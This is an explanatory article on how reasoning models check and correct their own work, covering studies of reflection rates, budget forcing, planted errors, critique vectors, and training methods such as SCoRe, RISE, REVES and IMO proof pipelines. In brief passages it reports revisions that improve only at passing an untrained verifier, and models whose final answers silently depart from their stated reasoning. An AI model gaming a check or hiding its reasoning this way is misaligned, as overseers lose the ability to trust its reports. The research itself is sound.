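A reasoning model may write "Wait, let me check that" in its chain of thought and redo a step without being asked to. The check may find and fix an error, confirm an answer the model has already reached, or just add length. To tell these cases apart, researchers have counted how often checks change the answer, forced models to continue past where they would have stopped, and planted errors to see whether models recover.

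### How reinforcement learning produces self-checks

OpenAI did not publish the training method behind o1, the model that popularised this kind of reasoning. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese developer DeepSeek gave the first detailed public account of how to train such a model. It trained a base model by reinforcement learning alone, without worked examples of reasoning, to produce R1-Zero.

In training, the model wrote 16 responses to each question. A program then rewarded each response for a correct final answer and for following the required format, but ignored the reasoning in between. The algorithm scored each response against the others in its group:

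advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose four of the 16 responses are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right response scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the text of the right responses more likely and the text of the wrong ones less likely. If responses that include a check are right more often, checks become more common, even though no rule rewards them. But the reward doesn't show which passages helped, so a pointless check in a right response gets the same credit as one that corrected the answer.

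During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses became much longer. DeepSeek counted ten words that suggest reflection, including "wait", "verify" and "mistake", which became five to seven times as common. The list also includes "but" and "however", which often have nothing to do with checking, and longer responses would contain more of the listed words anyway. The word "wait" was nearly absent early in training and spiked after step 8,000 of 10,400.

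DeepSeek also published what it called an "aha moment". While solving an equation with nested square roots, the model writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then starts again, but the published steps repeat its earlier ones. It squares both sides, isolates the remaining root and suggests squaring again. The passage ends before an answer, so it doesn't show whether the restart fixed anything. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) applies a stricter test, counting a passage as an "aha moment" only if the model changes its strategy, the change improves its performance, and earlier versions of the model usually failed the question and rarely made such changes.

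### How often a check changes the answer

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) used a language model to find every line in a chain of thought that gave a possible final answer. They called the text between one such answer and the next a reflection. For example, a response that gives 20, then 18 after a recheck, and then 18 twice more contains three reflections. If 18 is right, the first reflection corrected an error and the other two confirmed the answer. Human reviewers agreed with 94% of the 426 extracted answers they checked.

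Eight reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1-0528, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-8B, each wrote 3,427 responses to mathematics problems. More than 90% of the reflections repeated the previous answer or left a correct one correct. In most cases, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of all tokens, depending on the model, but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

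These figures understate how useful the checks are, because most first answers were already right. The share of errors that the checks removed is a more informative measure. Kang and colleagues trained a small model to detect Qwen3-8B's first answer and end its reasoning there, which allows a rough estimate of that share.

| Dataset | Accuracy, stopped at first answer | Accuracy, full reasoning | Tokens saved by stopping |
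|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 94.4% | 97.4% | 49.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 82.1% | 28.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 65.0% | 70.8% | 23.2% |
| Average of five datasets | 80.9% | 84.7% | 29.9% |

Continuing past the first answer cut the average error rate by a fifth, from 19.1% to 15.3%, and cut the error rate on MATH-500 by more than half. These are probably overestimates, since the detector may sometimes have stopped the model before it had a real answer. Stopping at the first answer lost 3.8 points of accuracy on average, slightly more than the biggest gain from reflection that the main analysis found in any model.

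The method also misses any check that the model makes before its first complete answer, and those checks may matter more. *FoE* (2026) classified how reasoning models responded to their errors in the first solution and in later ones. In the first solution, 67.1% of the responses were true corrections. In later solutions, less than 5% were true corrections, while 64.2% were "fake" corrections, which changed the wording but kept the faulty logic, and 31.1% were refusals to correct.

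Reinforcement learning also seems to improve the first answer much more than the checks that follow it. Kang and colleagues compared two open models before and after this training. In the 7B model, first-answer accuracy rose by 7.7 points, while the gain from later reflections grew by only 0.1. In the 32B model, the figures were 4.6 and 0.3. Some of the improvement in first answers may come from better checks made before the first answer, but this comparison cannot separate their effect from that of better initial reasoning.

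Fine-tuning models on examples of successful correction did not help much either. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on reasoning written by Qwen3-8B and varied the share of examples in which a reflection fixed an error. Whether that share was 0% or 100%, the models followed a wrong answer with a right one only about 4% to 6% of the time. This kind of training imitates examples, which is different from rewarding correction directly.

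A check could still be useful when it doesn't correct an answer. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) found that models with this behaviour were less likely to get stuck in repetition on complex problems. Counts of changed answers would not show that benefit.

### Forcing a model to continue

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced budget forcing in *s1*. The method blocks the marker that ends a model's thinking and adds the word "Wait" so that the model keeps reasoning. It can also cap the reasoning by inserting the marker early. They used it on s1-32B, a version of Qwen2.5-32B they had fine-tuned on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by a Google model.

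In one example, s1-32B goes through the letters of "raspberry" and counts two r's. After the software adds "Wait", the model rereads the question, counts again and gets three.

Budget forcing raised s1-32B's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 50% to 57% (15 to 17 of the 30 problems). The gain levelled off after six additions of "Wait", and blocking the end marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops. Length alone did not explain the improvement. When the software blocked the marker twice without adding a word, the AIME score stayed at 50% and accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 93.0% to 90.2%. When it added "Wait" both times, the model solved one more AIME problem and its MATH-500 score did not change.

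A later analysis, *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, found that adding "Wait" barely changed the answers to most problems. On some, the model switched back and forth between answers, so accuracy could rise, fall or stay the same. Most of the apparent benefit of longer reasoning came from the method's cap on reasoning length, which lowered accuracy when the cap was short.

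In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) added "Wait" many more times when testing three small models (1.5B to 8B parameters) that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. Accuracy rose at first and then fell in all three. The table shows results for the 1.5B model.

| Amount of thinking | GSM8K tokens | GSM8K accuracy | MATH-500 tokens | MATH-500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
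| Normal | 385 | 82.2% | 2,657 | 83.2% |
| Moderately extended | 1,100 | 87.3% | 4,983 | 84.7% |
| Greatly extended | 15,980 | 70.3% | 16,109 | 78.3% |

At about 16,000 thinking tokens per question, a majority vote over separate attempts reached roughly 92% on GSM8K, 22 points above a single extended chain.

Ghosal and colleagues argue that the early gain comes from more varied answers and that the model is not reasoning any better. They illustrate this with a simple model in which answers lie along a line and follow a bell curve with spread σ. The reward is another bell curve, with width σᵣ, centred on the right answer. If d is the distance between the two centres, then

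expected reward = 1/√(2π(σᵣ² + σ²)) × exp(−d² / (2(σᵣ² + σ²))).

If the typical answer is far from the right one, spreading the answers out puts more of them near the right one. The reward peaks when σᵣ² + σ² = d² and falls as the answers spread further. If the typical answer is already right, more spread lowers the reward.

Their measurements fit this account. On GSM8K, the entropy of the model's final answers, a measure of how varied they are, rose from 0.23 with normal thinking to 2.79 at about 6,100 tokens. But the bell curves are only an analogy, because a wrong answer to a mathematics problem gets no credit for being close. The rise and fall means that the keep and fix rates must change as the chain grows.

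These results come from small models that were forced to keep reasoning well past the point where they would have stopped, so they are weak evidence about the checks that models write unprompted. Adding "Wait" is still unreliable on newer models. *Budget Internalization* (2026) tried it on a version of Qwen3.5-4B that had learned to reason within a limit of about 4,000 tokens. The model used more tokens but did not regain the ability to improve its accuracy with them.

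### Planting an error in the reasoning

Studying how a model recovers from its own mistakes is hard because someone has to find them first. Experimenters can avoid this search by planting a mistake themselves. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted mistakes in four steps in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*.

1. The model writes the first 100 tokens of a solution.
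2. Llama 3.1 405B changes one detail, such as a number or an operator, to introduce an error.
3. The original model continues from the altered text as if it had written it.
4. Llama 3.1 405B compares the final answer with the correct one.

In one problem, Eliza earns 1.2 times her normal rate for overtime, but the planted text gives 1.5 times. Llama 3.3 70B continues with "However, the problem states she receives 1.2 times her regular rate" and reaches the right total. Models made other corrections without mentioning them. In a problem about ice cream, the planted text gives 20 servings per carton instead of 15, and Mistral's Nemo 12B divides by 15 in the next line.

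| Model | GSM8K, no planted error | GSM8K, planted error | MATH-500, no planted error | MATH-500, planted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% | 59.0% | 18.0% |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7% | 9.3% | 45.4% | 14.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% | 57.8% | 25.4% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% | 85.5% | 61.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 75.0% | 52.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% | 85.1% | 54.0% |
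| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% | 91.9% | 90.0% |

QwQ and R1 are reasoning models, and R1 lost very little accuracy. The two large non-reasoning models also recovered fairly often, sometimes with phrases such as "Wait a minute, let me double-check". Silver and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning strengthens an ability models already have. The small models usually continued from the error, which fits the self-correction blind spot that Tsui measured.

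QwQ's recovery also depended on which model had written the beginning. It recovered on 66.4% of GSM8K problems when it continued its own text but only 24.0% when it continued text by Llama 3.1 405B. R1 recovered almost equally often in both cases. Silver and colleagues suggest that QwQ's self-checking depends on a familiar style.

von Recum and colleagues tested a wider range of disruptions and then let a different model finish the reasoning. When QwQ-32B took over, it recovered about 98% of the time, whichever model had written the start. A 1.5B model recovered about 67% of the time. Adding "Wait" straight after the disruption often helped, but usually by less than ten percentage points.

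### Recovery that does not appear in the reasoning

In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 begin a chain of thought and end its part with an arithmetic mistake. The model being tested continued from there, and the researchers graded its chain of thought separately from the answer it then wrote for the user.

In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The planted text contains the error 3 + 4 = 6. A 32B model trained on R1's outputs uses the incorrect sum in its reasoning and calculates that Janet makes $20 a day. Its answer to the user then adds 3 and 4 correctly and gives $18, without mentioning the $20.

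On GSM8K problems with planted errors, three models trained on R1's outputs reached a wrong conclusion in their reasoning but gave the right answer 55% to 78% of the time. They corrected the error within their reasoning in fewer than 6% of cases. Qwen3-4B corrected the error within its reasoning in 42.7% of cases and only in its answer in another 20.1%.

Phan and colleagues call this a hidden ability to detect errors. To check whether the models had simply memorised the answers, they tested them on problems rewritten with new numbers, and the effect persisted. They also removed the question from the prompt, leaving only the faulty reasoning. The 32B model still recovered on 67% of the problems, compared with 74% when the prompt included the question.

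A simpler possible explanation is that the model redoes the sum in its answer to the user, which is itself a step-by-step solution, without detecting the earlier mistake. Removing the question does not rule this out, because the faulty reasoning can still contain the numbers needed, as it does in the egg problem. In another test, Phan and colleagues ended the reasoning immediately after the planted mistake. The four models then answered 67% to 81% of the GSM8K problems correctly, although they had only the start of a solution to follow.

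#### The critique vector

Phan and colleagues also looked for a trace of error detection in the models' internal activity. A model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. They compared two runs on each of 1,000 training problems. Both runs ended in a correct answer, but one followed correct reasoning and the other followed reasoning with a planted error. Averaging the difference in activations gave what they call the critique vector:

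v = average of (activations after faulty reasoning − activations after correct reasoning).

A simple classifier could tell the two kinds of run apart almost perfectly. To interpret the vector, Phan and colleagues found the words it made most likely. These included "wrongly", "Nope" and "Actually" for Qwen3-4B, and "Wait" and "however" for the 32B model.

They then added the vector to the models' activations as the models ran, which improved their ability to find mistakes in written solutions by about five points on one benchmark. On GSM8K problems with planted errors, adding the vector raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just above 50%. This is better evidence than the classifier result because it shows that changing the activations changes how well the model handles errors. However, adding the vector sometimes also made the model reject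 more correct solutions.

The effect was much smaller on ordinary problems. On AIME 2024 and 2025, no model solved more than two additional problems out of 30. On MATH-500, the changes ranged from a loss of 0.2 points to a gain of 1.4. The vector came from grade-school arithmetic, and Phan and colleagues suggest that failures on AIME are due more to missing knowledge than to errors the models failed to catch.

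### Why planted errors are easier than natural ones

Phan and colleagues also graded reasoning and answers without planting any errors. At most 1.9% of all problems had a right answer after wrong reasoning, but most of the reasoning was correct, so there were few errors to recover from. On the GSM8K problems where their reasoning was wrong, the three models trained on R1's outputs still gave the right answer 7% to 11% of the time, far below their recovery rate with planted errors.

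Part of the difference between planted and natural errors comes from the problems in which they occur. An experimenter can plant an error in the model's reasoning on a problem it would otherwise solve, so the model already has the knowledge to fix it. Natural errors occur mostly in problems the model finds difficult, where repeating the work may well produce the same mistake.

The planted errors were also unusually easy to find. Many of those used by Silver and colleagues contradicted a number in the question, so the model could find them by rereading the question. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that another model's edits may be unlike anything the tested model would write, which could make recovery artificially easy. They suggest planting wrong continuations that the tested model itself considers likely, and errors that send the whole solution in the wrong direction.

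Tests with planted errors can therefore show that a model can notice a mistake and recover from it, and they allow a fair comparison between models given the same text. However, they do not measure how many of its own errors a model will catch. For example, "Wait" reliably improved accuracy in Phan's tests with planted errors but had inconsistent effects when models worked from their own reasoning.

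## Can models be trained to verify and correct themselves?

Reinforcement learning on single responses mostly improves a model's first answer, so researchers have tried to train correction directly by having models practise revising answers, judging them, or both. This can improve the first answer, increase the gain from revision, or do both, and headline figures often combine the two effects.

### Why imitating corrections falls short

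The simplest approach is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example texts. *Generating Sequences by Learning to Self-Correct* (2022) used an early version of this approach to train a separate corrector to improve another model's drafts. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tested whether one model could learn from its own data to both write and correct drafts.

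They had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash attempt MATH problems twice and built two kinds of training set from the results. One, based on STaR, kept only the pairs in which a wrong first answer became right. The other paired wrong answers with correct answers to the same problem. They also tried adding examples in which both answers were correct, to teach the model when to leave an answer alone. The table shows results on MATH-500. The last two columns are shares of all problems.

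| Training | First answer | Second answer | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Successful corrections, plus correct–correct examples | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Wrong–right pairs | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Wrong–right pairs, plus correct–correct examples | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |

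Training only on successful corrections made the model change more correct answers to wrong ones than before, since every example called for a change. Adding examples in which both answers were correct prevented most of these errors, but mainly by discouraging changes of any kind. Adding them to the wrong–right pairs stopped the model from fixing any answers. Kumar and colleagues call this "behaviour collapse".

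The other problem is that the mistakes in the training set come from the model before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning changes which mistakes it makes. As training on the pairs went on, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of old answers but worse at correcting its new ones. Similarly, in code, a version of Gemini 1.0 Pro trained on pairs repaired 59.8% of a set of faulty programs written by PaLM 2, up from 47.3% before training. But on HumanEval, reviewing its own programs lowered its accuracy from 56.1% to 54.3%.

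### How SCoRe rewards correction

Reinforcement learning solves the problem of outdated mistakes, because the model practises on answers it has just written, but it does not prevent collapse, in which the model learns to repeat its first answer. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded only the second answer, accuracy rose on both attempts but the gap between them did not grow. On the training problems, a model can score equally well by improving a poor first answer or by giving its best answer first and repeating it. Repetition is easier to learn, but it does not help on a new problem where the first answer is wrong.

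Their method, SCoRe, makes repetition less attractive in two stages.

1. The model earns a reward for a correct second answer, while a strong penalty keeps its first answers close to those of the original model. The penalty is a KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Since the first answers can barely change, the model has to earn its reward by improving on them.
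2. The model earns rewards for both answers, plus a bonus for progress between them. If r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the second answer earns r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁).

Kumar and colleagues set α to 10. The model then receives a reward of 11 for correcting a wrong answer, 1 for keeping a correct one, 0 for failing to correct a wrong one, and −10 for changing a correct one to a wrong one.

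A bonus this large could encourage the model to save its effort for the second attempt. If training credited the first answer with the second answer's reward as well as its own, a wrong answer followed by a right one would earn 11 in total, compared with 2 for two right answers. SCoRe avoids this incentive by crediting each answer only with its own reward, so a wrong first answer earns nothing.

| Model and test | First answer before training | First answer after | Second answer after | Fixed | Broken |
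|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, MATH-500 | 52.6% | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro, HumanEval | 53.7% | 52.4% | 64.6% | 15.2% | 3.0% |

On MATH, 7.4 points of the improvement came from better first answers and 4.4 from correction. The keep rate rose from 70% to 98% and the fix rate from about 10% to 14.5%, so the model mainly learned to stop changing correct answers to wrong ones. On HumanEval, the whole gain came from correction. The model fixed 25 of the 164 programs and broke five, even though it was trained only on MBPP.

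Kumar and colleagues describe the MATH result as a 15.6-point improvement in self-correction. Most of that figure is the 11.2 points that the untrained model lost on review. They had told the model there might be an error "because of lack of understanding of the question", and the loss depended heavily on that prompt. With Self-Refine's prompts, the same untrained model lost only one point. Newer models are also a harder baseline to beat. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, prompted review without special training improved accuracy on every benchmark when results were pooled across models, although Claude Haiku 4.5 got worse on a word-association game.

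A better baseline is ordinary reinforcement learning on single answers, which Kumar and colleagues also ran. The resulting model scored 61.8% on MATH in one attempt and 59.4% after reviewing its answers. SCoRe's score after two attempts was 2.6 points, or 13 problems, above that model's first-attempt score. Removing SCoRe's first stage reduced the gain from correction from 4.4 points to 2.2, and removing the bonus reduced it to 2.6.

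SCoRe also made revision competitive with sampling more answers. With a budget of 32 answers per problem, a majority vote over separate attempts raised accuracy by 7.4 points. Using the same budget for 16 attempts, each revised once, raised it by 10.5 points.

The benefit did not extend far beyond the two attempts used in training. Over ten attempts on MATH, accuracy rose slightly after the second and then levelled off. If the keep and fix rates had stayed constant, accuracy would have reached about 81% by the tenth. Kumar and colleagues suspect that later answers soon stop resembling those the model trained on. Another likely cause is that the remaining errors are harder to fix.

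### RISE and practice over several turns

Two months before SCoRe, *Recursive Introspection* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced RISE, a method for training models to improve over several turns. RISE uses repeated rounds of fine-tuning instead of continuous reinforcement learning.

1. The current model attempts a problem several times in a row, with its earlier attempts in the prompt.
2. For each attempt, a stronger model supplies a better answer. In another version, the model samples 16 answers of its own and the best one is used.
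3. The model is fine-tuned to give the better answer after seeing the failed attempts, with more weight on answers that earned a higher reward.
4. The updated model produces new attempts, and the process repeats.

At test time, the model must try again after every answer, right or wrong, and a majority vote over its successive answers decides the result. The vote matters because forced revision still makes some correct answers wrong. In one example, Ryan plants two flowers a day for 15 days and five fail to grow. The model correctly answers 25 on its first two turns, gets 35 on its third by adding the five instead of subtracting them, and returns to 25 on its fourth.

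The table compares a vote over five successive answers with a vote over five separate first answers from the same trained model.

| Model and test | First answer before training | First answer after | Five successive answers | Five separate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, GSM8K | 10.5% | 37.3% | 55.0% | 51.0% |
| Llama 2 7B, MATH | 1.9% | 5.8% | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | 33.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 50.6% |
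| Mistral 7B, MATH | 7.5% | 6.7% | 18.4% | 9.5% |
| Llama 3 8B without a stronger teacher, GSM8K | 45.3% | 65.6% | 73.8% | 80.7% |

Mistral's first answers barely changed, so nearly all of its improvement came from later turns, and revision clearly beat separate attempts. Llama 2's first answers improved mostly because of an initial round of fine-tuning on a stronger model's examples, which alone raised its GSM8K score to 32.9%. Without a stronger teacher, Llama 3 improved over five turns, but voting over separate answers scored seven points higher. Qu and colleagues had the resources for only one round of training in that setting.

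Llama 2 kept improving its answers for more turns than it was trained on. Two rounds of training taught it to improve its first and second answers, and at test time its prompt included only the latest two exchanges. Compared with its first answers, its GSM8K accuracy was 6.3 points higher after two turns, 13.4 after three and 17.7 after five. The short history probably helped by keeping later prompts similar to those used in training.

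A model does not always learn best from its own mistakes. In one experiment, Mistral 7B reached 62.7% on GSM8K after training on Llama 2's failed attempts, compared with 59.2% after training on its own. Llama 2, however, did worse with Mistral's mistakes than with its own. Qu and colleagues suggest that a weaker model struggles to learn from a stronger model's errors.

### Training the check as well as the revision

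SCoRe and RISE train a model to revise its answer when asked, but not to state whether the answer is correct. Two designs from 2025 add this verdict so that the model can decide when to stop revising.

*S²R* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to write a solution, judge it, and then stop if it judges the solution correct or try again if not. Training starts with about 3,000 to 4,600 worked examples, depending on the model, each with up to four attempts. The failed attempts come from the model being trained, and harder problems get longer examples. The model is trained to reproduce the verdicts and the final correct solution, but not the wrong solutions.

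The models reached some of the verdicts by solving the problem again and comparing answers. To get a different view of the solution, Ma and colleagues also prompted models to verify an answer without re-solving the problem.

Reinforcement learning then strengthens both skills, using one of two kinds of reward. Suppose the model writes a wrong solution, correctly rejects it, writes a right solution and correctly accepts it. An outcome-level reward gives the whole response +1 because the final solution is right. A process-level reward scores each step separately, giving −1 for the wrong solution and +1 for each of the other three steps. Ma and colleagues found that process-level rewards made the intermediate steps more accurate and might suit weaker models, while outcome-level rewards worked better for stronger models because they gave them more freedom to explore.

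Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B to verify and correct its own solutions raised its accuracy on MATH-500 from 51.0% to 81.6%. The gain includes better first solutions, and little of it can be specific to explicit checking, because fine-tuning the same model on an equal number of long reasoning examples from QwQ-32B-Preview raised accuracy to 80.2%, only seven fewer problems solved out of 500.

*ReVISE* (2025) uses preference learning, which trains a model to favour the better of two outputs. The model learns first to judge whether an answer needs more work, then to improve it. After answering, it either stops or writes a marker that starts a revision. The decoder, the procedure that chooses the output, also uses the model's confidence in its verdict.

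*ReVISE* tests whether revision uses the first answer by comparing the full method with two baselines. One baseline stopped at the marker and kept the first answer. The other discarded that answer and sampled a new one from the original question. The full method beat both, so some of its gain came from building on the first answer and not just from making a second attempt.

### REVES: turning near misses into new problems

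When a model in multi-turn training gives two wrong answers and then a right one, a reward for the final success also reinforces the wrong answers. *REVES* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by treating each wrong answer as the start of a new exercise.

REVES gives the current model up to eight attempts at each problem and, after each failure, tells it only that its answer was incorrect. It keeps the runs that start with a wrong answer and end with a right one, and turns the intermediate answers into separate prompts, some for revising the answer and others for judging whether it is correct. The model trains on these prompts and the original problems with ordinary single-turn reinforcement learning. REVES replaces the old runs with new ones in each epoch (a pass through the training data) because the model stops making its earlier mistakes.

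The method rests on a simple identity. If a loop stops at its first correct answer, its chance of success within K attempts is

P(success) = Σₜ P(no success before attempt t) × P(attempt t succeeds | no success before).

The total therefore rises when the model becomes more likely to recover from any wrong answer it actually reaches. But the identity assumes that the loop stops once an answer is right, as it does with oracle labels, so leaving a correct answer alone adds nothing to the total.

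The results for Qwen2.5-7B reflect that assumption. The table compares REVES with reinforcement learning on single answers, using either oracle labels or the model's own confidence to decide when to stop the loop. This confidence depends on how concentrated the token probabilities are near the end of an answer.

| Test and training | First answer | 4 attempts, own confidence | 4 attempts, oracle | 32 attempts, oracle |
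|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, single answers | 17.9% | 18.7% | 21.4% | 33.5% |
| AIME 2024, REVES | 14.9% | 19.6% | 25.9% | 45.7% |
| AIME 2025, single answers | 10.4% | 12.5% | 13.4% | 22.9% |
| AIME 2025, REVES | 9.3% | 15.1% | 22.3% | 40.5% |
| MATH-500, single answers | 76.1% | 78.6% | 79.4% | 85.9% |
| MATH-500, REVES | 76.8% | 76.2% | 85.6% | 94.7% |

REVES hardly changed the accuracy of first answers on MATH-500 and slightly lowered it on AIME, so its gains come from revision. With oracle labels, these gains are large and continue well past the eight attempts used in training. On AIME 2024, its lead over ordinary training grew from 4.5 points at four attempts to 12.2 at 32. When the model's own confidence replaced the oracle labels, the lead on AIME was only one to three points, and REVES did worse than ordinary training on MATH-500. Allowing 16 attempts and requiring higher confidence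 raised its MATH-500 score to 81.6%, with an average of almost nine rounds per question.

Coding is a more realistic setting because a programmer can run the public test cases that come with a problem. Liu and colleagues stopped the loop when the program passed these tests and otherwise returned the failures to the model, then graded the final program on hidden tests as well. On LiveCodeBench problems from August 2024 to January 2025, the REVES model scored 18.9% on its first attempt, 23.8% with four attempts and 29.5% with 32. The model trained on single answers scored 18.0%, 20.8% and 23.0% respectively.

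Training for revision closed a large gap between revision and fresh attempts, but did not clearly make revision better. With the ordinarily trained model, best-of-N sampling scored 27.8% and revision scored 23.0%. With the REVES model, best-of-N scored 29.3%, almost the same as revision.

### Why the verifier needs an outside signal

Models learn to use a verdict on their answers more easily than they learn to produce one. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) shows this with small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on an artificial task based on 3-SAT, which involves deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of logical conditions. The network had to copy a string if the conditions could be satisfied and reverse it if they could not. It learned to correct itself with a verifier's feedback, but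 there are only two possible responses, so feedback that one is wrong reveals the other. The task therefore tests whether a network can act on feedback, and gives little evidence about whether it can find its own errors.

Training a model to find its errors is harder, because a verifier trained only on known final answers can learn to reject a solution without learning to show where the reasoning failed. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) use reference solutions to locate the errors. A model that cannot find a flaw unaided can often find it by comparing the attempt with a correct solution.

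In one method, one copy of the model, the teacher, is given the reference solution. Another copy, the student, is given only the problem and the attempt, and is trained to match the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible critique. The student trains on critiques it generates itself and also receives a reward for correct verdicts. At test time, it works without reference solutions.

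Wu and Raghunathan used Qwen3-8B as both generator and verifier, running the loop for up to 20 rounds on mathematics problems that the model solved less than 20% of the time. They trained only the verifier, so the first answers stayed the same and any gain came from better checking. On the "Hard" problems, which the model had solved at least once in 32 tries, the trained verifier raised final accuracy from 20.6% to 27.4%. On the "Hardest" problems, which it had never solved, accuracy reached 5.5%, up to twice the figure with an untrained verifier. The much larger Qwen3-32B scored 17.8% and 2.7% on the two sets without verification.

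The gains on science questions were larger. Accuracy on the hardest set was 1.5% without verification, 2.1% with an untrained verifier and 21.0% with the trained one. Some of this gain may come from subject knowledge that the verifier learned from the reference solutions and passed on in its critiques.

Other ways of training the verifier did much worse. Rewarding correct verdicts alone helped only slightly. Fine-tuning on critiques written by the teacher did not help. Wu and Raghunathan attribute this to the same mismatch that undermines imitation of corrections, in which the student learns from the teacher's text but has to continue from its own. A reward from GPT-5.2 for good critiques, modelled on a method for training proof verifiers, also had little effect. With an untrained verifier, scores rose over the rounds but accuracy did not, so the revisions were only getting better at passing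 the check.

They also gave every loop perfect verdicts to measure how much the critiques alone helped. On the Hard problems, critiques from the untrained model added 5.2 points compared with a bare statement that the solution appeared to be incorrect. Critiques from the trained verifier added another 3.2 points.

#### Training the generator inside the loop

Wu and Raghunathan then trained the generator to use the critiques. They started from a model that had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning, and rewarded it when its answer at the end of the loop was correct. The table shows average accuracy across the Hard and Hardest mathematics problems.

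| Training of the generator | First answer | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 23.7% | 30.4% |
| In the loop, with its own critiques | 29.8% | 39.4% |
| In the loop, with the trained verifier | 31.2% | 43.3% |

With the trained verifier, final accuracy was 12.9 points higher than with ordinary training. The first answer accounted for 7.5 of those points, and larger gains over later rounds accounted for the other 5.4. Continuing ordinary reinforcement learning for the same number of steps brought no improvement.

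The model in the middle row never saw a reference solution or a critique from a trained verifier, yet it achieved most of the gain. It still needed known final answers for its reward. Reference solutions helped produce better critiques, but practice with imperfect critiques also helped as long as an outside check decided which final answers were right.

Whether revision beat best-of-N depended on how the generator had been trained. At the same number of attempts, revision did better than fresh answers for the original Qwen3-8B and for the model trained inside the loop. It did worse for the model trained only to give good first answers, which had not been trained to use feedback.

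## How do check-and-revise loops produce olympiad and research proofs?

Most of the experiments so far used problems with short answers, which can be checked against a key or counted in a vote. A proof has no such answer, and each of its steps has to follow. Rewarding right answers does not reliably teach a model to reason soundly, because it can reach the right number through faulty steps. Relying on short answers also limits how much of mathematics the earlier methods can handle. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) notes that the vast majority of open problems call for a proof of a general statement, whereas a program can only test a specific object such as a number or a graph.

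A proof gives a critic more to work with, because the critic can identify the step that fails and explain why. The model can then repair that step and keep the rest. Since 2025, several systems built on this idea have reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for secondary-school students. Contestants get six problems over two sessions of four and a half hours each. Each problem is worth seven points, for a maximum of 42.

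### Huang and Yang's pipeline

Huang and Yang (2025) built the loop in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* from prompts alone, with no extra training, web search or code. The same model fills every role.

1. Draft. The model writes a solution. The prompt puts rigour first and tells the model to report a partial result if it cannot find a complete proof.
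2. Self-improvement. The model reviews its draft and continues to work on it.
3. Verification. The model goes through the solution step by step and writes a bug report. The prompt forbids it to fix anything.
4. Review of the report. The model re-examines each reported issue and deletes any that is not real. This step is optional.
5. Correction. The model revises the solution and returns to step 3. If it disagrees with an item in the report, it rewrites the passage to make it clearer, as an author might after a mistaken referee's report.
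6. Decision. The pipeline accepts a solution that passes five checks out of five. It rejects one that still has serious problems after many rounds.

The bug report sorts problems into two kinds. A critical error breaks the logic, such as inferring A − C > B − D from A > B and C > D, which would give 2 > 3 when A = 5, B = 4, C = 3 and D = 1. The verifier then skips everything that depends on the error but still checks independent parts, such as the other cases in a proof by cases. A justification gap is a step that may be true but lacks a full argument. The verifier treats that step as true and checks the rest of the proof. The report therefore gives the reviser problems from throughout the proof and shows whether each one needs a new argument or just a fuller one.

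In Huang and Yang's experience, the verifier seldom missed a critical error, though they did not measure its error rates. They expected a few more checks to catch any errors it missed. That is reasonable if the misses are random, but repeated checks cannot catch an error that the model never recognises.

#### How fair was the comparison?

The pipeline solved five of the six problems from IMO 2025 with each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. Huang and Yang compared this with results from MathArena, a project that tests models on recent competitions. MathArena had each model write 32 solutions to a problem and choose the best one, and human graders then marked that solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned 31.6% of the points, Grok-4 21.4% and GPT-5 38.1%.

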